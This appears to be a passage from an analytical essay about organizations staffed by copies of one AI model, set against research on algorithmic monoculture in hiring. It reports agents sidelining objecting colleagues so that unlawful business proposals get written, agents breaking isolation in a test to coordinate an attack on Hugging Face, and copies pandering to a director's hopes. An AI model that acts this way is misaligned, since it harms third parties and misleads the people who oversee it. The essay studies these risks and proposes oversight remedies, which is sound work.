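### What happened to the objectors

The AI organizations that Shen and colleagues built give the most direct evidence on whether objecting copies can slow a department down. Their AI consultancy received ten requests for business proposals, each based on conduct that American regulators had alleged was unlawful. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its market presence and profit margins, which the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory lending.

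Some agents in the consultancy objected or refused to help, although they were copies of the same model as the rest. Colleagues busy with their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised concerns, then left the objectors out of later emails. They kept forwarding work to each other, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to refuse. If an agent working alone refuses, the client gets no proposal, but in the consultancy a refusal only removed the agent that refused.

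On a seven-point scale for adherence to Claude's behavior guidelines, proposals from organizations of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points lower than those from single agents. Refusals, which earn a perfect score, account for about 22% of that gap. When Shen and colleagues excluded them, organizations still scored 2.27 points lower. Another AI model did the grading, but people also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organizations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

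An agent may object even when its colleagues have identical weights, but the objection has little effect if they can proceed without its agreement. A company that wants objections to count could require the objecting agent's approval before a proposal leaves the department, or send the agent's concerns directly to a person.

Results for Opus 4.5, a newer model, fit the idea that the choice of model influences how the whole department behaves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in guideline scores between single agents and organizations in the consultancy was 0.483 with Opus 4.1 but only 0.045 with Opus 4.5. In a software task about treating patients with suspected sepsis, it fell from 0.154 to 0.007. In a news recommendation system, the gap stayed at 0.142 because single agents and organizations both scored about 0.21 higher with Opus 4.5. Organizations there improved but still did worse than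 single agents.

The software team also showed how copies can produce bold options without rivalry. On the sepsis task, organizations of Opus 4.1 tried a wider range of methods than single agents did and found most of the solutions with the lowest cost per patient. Those solutions also missed the most cases of sepsis. This resembles the example in which the boldest of many slightly different copies sets the policy, except that here the copies were working together.

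Shen and colleagues weren't studying escalation. Each organization produced one proposal or program, not a series of increasingly bold ones, and its agents had no reason to compete. Every organization used a single model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have gone further.

### When a group departs from its members

Testing one copy may not tell a company how a whole department will behave. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show that such predictions can fail even in a very simple game. Two agents meet at random, and each picks one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The game continues until the population settles on one word or time runs out.

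Every population consisted of copies of one model. For each possible memory, Flint and colleagues measured how likely the model was to choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on eleven word pairs.

Sometimes the group amplified a preference that single agents already had. Other times it developed a strong preference when single agents had none, or settled on the word they had initially disfavored. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

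Larger groups were more predictable. A single GPT-4o agent was neutral between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, and 98% with 100. With 1,000 agents, the outcome was practically certain. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, the preference reversed as group size increased. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

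This seems to conflict with the song experiment, in which separate worlds of the same model developed different favorites. The difference may be due to how information spread. In the song experiment, every agent saw the same running count, so a few early choices could influence everyone who came later. In the word game, each agent saw only its own recent meetings, so in a large population no early choice reached many agents. Whether departments of copies end up alike or different may therefore depend on whether they share a public count of choices.

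Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. Neither word in the game is a bolder version of the other, so the game can't show escalation. The models were also old by late 2026. Still, the result plausibly suggests that a company planning to run 100 interacting copies should test 100, because testing one copy or a group of ten doesn't reliably predict how 100 will behave.

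### Discussion does not always lead to extremes

Psychologists have found that discussion can push a group of people further in the direction it already favored, an effect known as group polarization. If agents did the same, a department might escalate simply by talking. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They gave four agents starting opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and had them discuss a question until they agreed. Polarization would have moved the average above its starting value of 1.5.

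Across 24 discussions, the average opinion shifted by −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the discussions are independent, the 95% interval is about −0.33 to +0.15, so a large average shift toward the extreme is unlikely. In 21 of the 24 discussions, the final average was between 1 and 2. The agents seem to have reached agreement mostly by compromising.

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce polarization by adding a sentence to each agent's instructions. Telling agents that they would rather say what they thought than settle in the middle made discussions two and a half times as long, but opinions stayed about where they were. None of the four sentences that should have increased polarization clearly did.

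This result makes it less likely that discussion alone drives copies to extremes. It has less bearing on pandering, because no superior was listening. The agents also had to reach agreement, and their assigned opinions left room for compromise, whereas copies that all begin with the same opinion would have no differences to settle.

Other simulations have produced different results. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Piao and colleagues in which agents discussing politics formed ties with others who held similar views, and their opinions polarized as they kept talking. Agents that can choose whom to talk to can avoid those who disagree with them, unlike four agents who must agree with each other. The consultants in Shen and colleagues' experiment, for example, dropped objectors from their emails.

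Zhu and colleagues' own experiment compared groups of people with simulated groups on three foreign-policy questions. Each simulated member was a copy of GPT-4o with a persona based on survey answers. After discussion, the copies' views varied less than people's on two of the questions. On the third, which asked whether to take a risk in responding to an epidemic, the copies disagreed slightly more than people did. In groups with a leader, the average variance of members' final choices on that question was 0.178 for copies and 0.142 for people. Personas can therefore restore some variety, but not reliably. Where they don't, a superior who picks the boldest view has a narrower range to choose from and hears fewer objections.

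### How uniformly agents acted in a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

This incident is evidence about copies only if the agents ran on the same model. OpenAI states that an unreleased research prototype primarily drove the incident, so most of the activity came from copies of one model. The counts of 1,200 and 700 may still include agents running on other models.

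If the weights alone had determined each agent's decision, nearly all the copies would have joined or nearly all would have stayed out. About 58% joined, so other factors must have mattered, such as what each agent had read or how far it had got with its task. The figure can't measure how strongly the copies' decisions were correlated, because the agents were in contact with each other and those that didn't join may never have had the chance. The counts also leave out any agents that never used the board.

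The 500 or so agents that communicated but didn't join evidently failed to prevent the attack. This matches the rule in the ten-proposal example that lets the boldest members set the policy, with no veto for the others. Variation among copies offers little protection if the eager ones can act without the rest.

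## The parallel with algorithmic monoculture

A related problem arises from algorithmic monoculture, in which many separate decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones. Many employers, for example, screen job applicants with software from the same few vendors. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. The best-developed results concern hiring, and only some of them apply to a director whose staff are copies of one model.

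### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like crop disease. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The human evaluators' errors are independent, but firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

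Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order. A higher φ means more accurate rankings. In this example, φ is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator therefore ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

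| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses its evaluator | 1.2415 | 1.2271 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.2815 | 1.2388 |

A firm hires better people on average if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, the average quality of each firm's hires is 1.2388, slightly lower than if both had kept their evaluators.

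The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.478. The firm that hires second must take the runner-up from the same ranking, who is worth 1.000 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random. If both firms had used evaluators, the second hire would have been worth 1.054. The loss of 0.054 on the second hire outweighs the gain of 0.049 on the first.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for some algorithm, however accurate the evaluators are, if rankings meet two conditions:

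- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate that a ranking puts first is worth more on average than the one it puts second. In the example, the difference is 0.095 for the evaluators.
- The firm that hires second does better if its competitor's ranking is less accurate. In the example, a second firm with an evaluator averages 1.054 after a competitor with an evaluator, and 1.026 after a competitor with the algorithm.

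Mallows rankings always meet both conditions, but in this example the trap occurs only when the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, a firm would rather keep its evaluator when the other firm adopts the algorithm, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain by sharing it.

The loss is also small, at 0.2% here and about 4% in an example from the paper with three candidates and normally distributed errors. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking causes no loss. The model therefore shows that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions in normal conditions, but not that the loss is usually large.

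### Rejected everywhere

Applicants have a different worry, which is that every employer will turn down the same people. In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by comparing how often all the systems fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

H = P(all k systems fail a person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

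Here fᵢ is the failure rate of system i. If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants will be rejected by all three, and H is 1. If they use the same algorithm, all three will reject the same 50%, and H is 4.

In one set of experiments, models for different tasks were more likely to fail the same people if they had been trained on the same data. Building models on a shared foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, such models were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the shared weights unchanged than when they retrained them. Copies of one model in a department are an extreme case, since all their weights are the same.

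*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real decisions. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position scores how they played. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have produced about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected every time.

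Applying more widely would have helped, since each of the 939 applicants passed at least 52 of the 495 vendor models the researchers tested. With a more realistic choice of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The study doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from using one vendor. The models reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so they often evaluated the same record, and some applicants may have been stronger than others. For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which 108 large American companies received 83,000 made-up résumés, and rejections overlapped only as much as chance predicts. But those résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree about them.

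The evidence on language models lies between two extremes. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 paper, compared 50 models on six prediction tasks to test for monoculture and for the opposite problem, in which equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's fate depends on which one an institution happens to use. The models made similar predictions, but they rarely all failed the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

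How much monoculture an analysis finds depends partly on the analyst's choices. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used to measure correlated errors. After adjusting for question difficulty, they found much less excess agreement between models, and sometimes none. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' answers. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly vanished, because any question that all those models got wrong counted as hard. It reappeared as they added other companies' models.

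A company that studies only copies of one model also can't tell a shared error from a hard question. The earlier test for pandering avoids this problem because it changes the director's stated hope while keeping the question the same.

### Three objections to monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three objections and conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-authored the two-firm model.

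The most common objection to algorithmic monoculture is that it excludes some people from every opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan find this unconvincing because the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so about as many people end up without one with or without monoculture. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If nothing is known about the rankings, each candidate also has the same one-in-three chance of being left out, in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their conclusion can change if people know how the algorithms are biased.

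Another objection concerns agency, the ability to improve one's chances through effort. A single algorithm might make effort futile, or it might give everyone one system to game. Hedden and Raghavan find such considerations on both sides. For example, separate algorithms reward people who can afford to send many applications, which tends to favor the wealthy. They conclude that agency gives no compelling reason to prefer separate algorithms.

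Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. But the best results came when all firms shared the average of those independent estimates, so the harm came from having less information, not from using the same ranking. They doubt that such an average is always practical, because somebody would have to collect every firm's judgment.

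A shared algorithm may also explore too little. If it always picks what looks best so far, a good option that starts with a few unlucky results may never be tried again. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share their experience are more likely to gather enough evidence to identify the better of two options. They call this perhaps the most compelling objection, but they also note that many platforms experiment deliberately and that competition for candidates forces firms to try people further down the list.

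### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the price of anarchy in a hiring market is at most 2, for any number of firms and rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm model.) The price of anarchy is the best achievable total value of all hires divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its own choice of ranking.

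The proof divides the hires in the best possible outcome into those a competitor would have taken earlier in the equilibrium and those still available when their firm's turn came. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half of that total, because it includes those people. Otherwise, the second group accounts for more than half. The firms could then have expected at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, they must already be getting at least half.

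The paper calls this result reassuring, but losing half the value would be serious. The examples in the two-firm model are more reassuring because their losses are much smaller.

The bound also depends on a condition. For any two candidates, given where the others are ranked, a ranking must be at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to

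1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

If rankings can be biased in any way, the loss has no fixed bound and can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

### One superior instead of many firms

A department staffed by copies of one model resembles a monoculture in that its members share errors, and each decision to use the model can make sense on its own. A company that fills its positions one at a time has good reason to choose the most accurate model for each, but it may end up with the same errors in all of them.

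The trap in the two-firm model, however, depends on separate owners. A firm that adopts the algorithm gains from it and ignores the harm to its competitor, whereas a company that owns every position bears the whole loss. The company might overlook the harm from shared errors, but it has no incentive to accept it. The trap could return if the heads of sales and finance each chose a model and answered only for their own results.

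A company can also correct the problem more easily than a market can. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues point out that one organization acting alone can't always undo outcome homogenization across a market. But a director within a company can test her copies, change their instructions, replace the model, or ask a person.

One part of Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument applies even without competing firms. They describe a hiring committee with two jobs to fill. It can hire the top two candidates from one ranking, or hire the top candidate and make a new ranking the next day for the second job. If the committee is as accurate as the evaluators in the earlier example, the second hire is worth 1.000 when chosen from the old ranking and 1.054 when chosen from an independent new one. The same applies to a director who asks for a second opinion, although an opinion from another copy of the same model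 is worth less to her than one from an independent person.

The advantage of pooling information also applies to a department, where Hedden and Raghavan's practical difficulty mostly disappears because all the reports already go to the director. But when the copies have read the same files, the other reports add little to the first, and averaging the reports does not remove the pandering they share.

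Competition for candidates gives a hiring market some protection that a department lacks. Two firms can't hire the same person, so even identical rankings lead to different hires. Hedden and Raghavan contrast this with film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor. The department's reports are more like awards, because ten copies of a model can all endorse the same plan.

Award shows have a reason to choose different winners, since viewers would lose interest if every show honored the same actor. A company could try to give its copies a similar reason by rewarding disagreement, but this may not work. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which rewarding divergence made people's choices diverge but left language models' choices as similar as before.

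The director sees all the reports together, whereas few people in a hiring market see every decision about an applicant. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that correlated failure among agents can look like genuine agreement to an overseer.

### Errors that follow the wish

Pandering errors favor whatever the superior hopes for, whereas ranking errors in the two-firm model don't favor anyone in particular. With a pull of 0.2, forecasts are 1 point too high when the director's hope exceeds the evidence by 5 points, and 8 points too high when it exceeds the evidence by 40. The copies are therefore least reliable when she is most mistaken, which is when an accurate report would be most valuable.

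A model's average accuracy can hide pandering. Suppose the director's hope matches the evidence in nine decisions out of ten and is 40 points too high in the tenth. If pandering adds 8 points of error to the tenth decision, the average error rises by only 0.8 points, but all of it comes from the one decision where she needed correcting.

Even so, a pandering forecast can be useful. As long as the pull is less than 1, the average report is closer to the evidence than her hope is. A forecast that is 8 points too high, for example, is much better than a hope that is 40 points too high. Votes are riskier because a small shift can change a yes to a no, as it did in the earlier decision about hiring staff.

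The direction of the error also matters for exclusion. Suppose the director dislikes a good project, and each reviewer has only a 40% chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one of ten reviewers will support it is 99.4% if they are independent, but 40% if they are copies that all vote the same way. A company with a fixed budget may still fund as many projects as before, so that part of Hedden and Raghavan's reply still applies.

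Their result about equal chances does not apply here, because it assumes that nobody knows which way the rankings are biased. Pandering copies are biased against whatever the superior dislikes. The exclusion objection is therefore stronger for a department of copies than for a hiring market, at least if the copies have accurate information about what she wants.

### Experiments and the welfare bound

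The concern about exploration also applies here, since nobody learns how a rejected project would have turned out. With a human staff, one stubborn reviewer might persuade the director to run a trial. But part of this problem comes from having one person decide, not from using copies. Hedden and Raghavan's separate groups learn more because each acts on its own judgment, whereas the director's subordinates only advise her. She could recover some of that learning by funding a few rejected projects at random.

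The bound on welfare loss does not apply to correlated pandering. It describes firms that choose their own rankings and divide a pool of candidates, not a superior who combines reports about one decision. Pandering can also violate the bound's central condition, that rankings be right at least as often as wrong.

In the earlier decision about hiring staff, each copy with a pull of 0.2 voted correctly 40% of the time, so the right answer was two thirds as likely as the wrong one. If rankings in a hiring market were equally biased, δ would be 1/3 and the bound would rise from 2 to 3.25. With a pull of 0.5, each copy would vote correctly only about 12.5% of the time, and the bound would be about 50, too loose to be reassuring.

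The remedies also differ. In a hiring market, variety among models is valuable in itself because it gives applicants a second chance and firms new information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individuals, but that ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety. For a director worried about pandering, variety helps only if some of the models don't pander to her.
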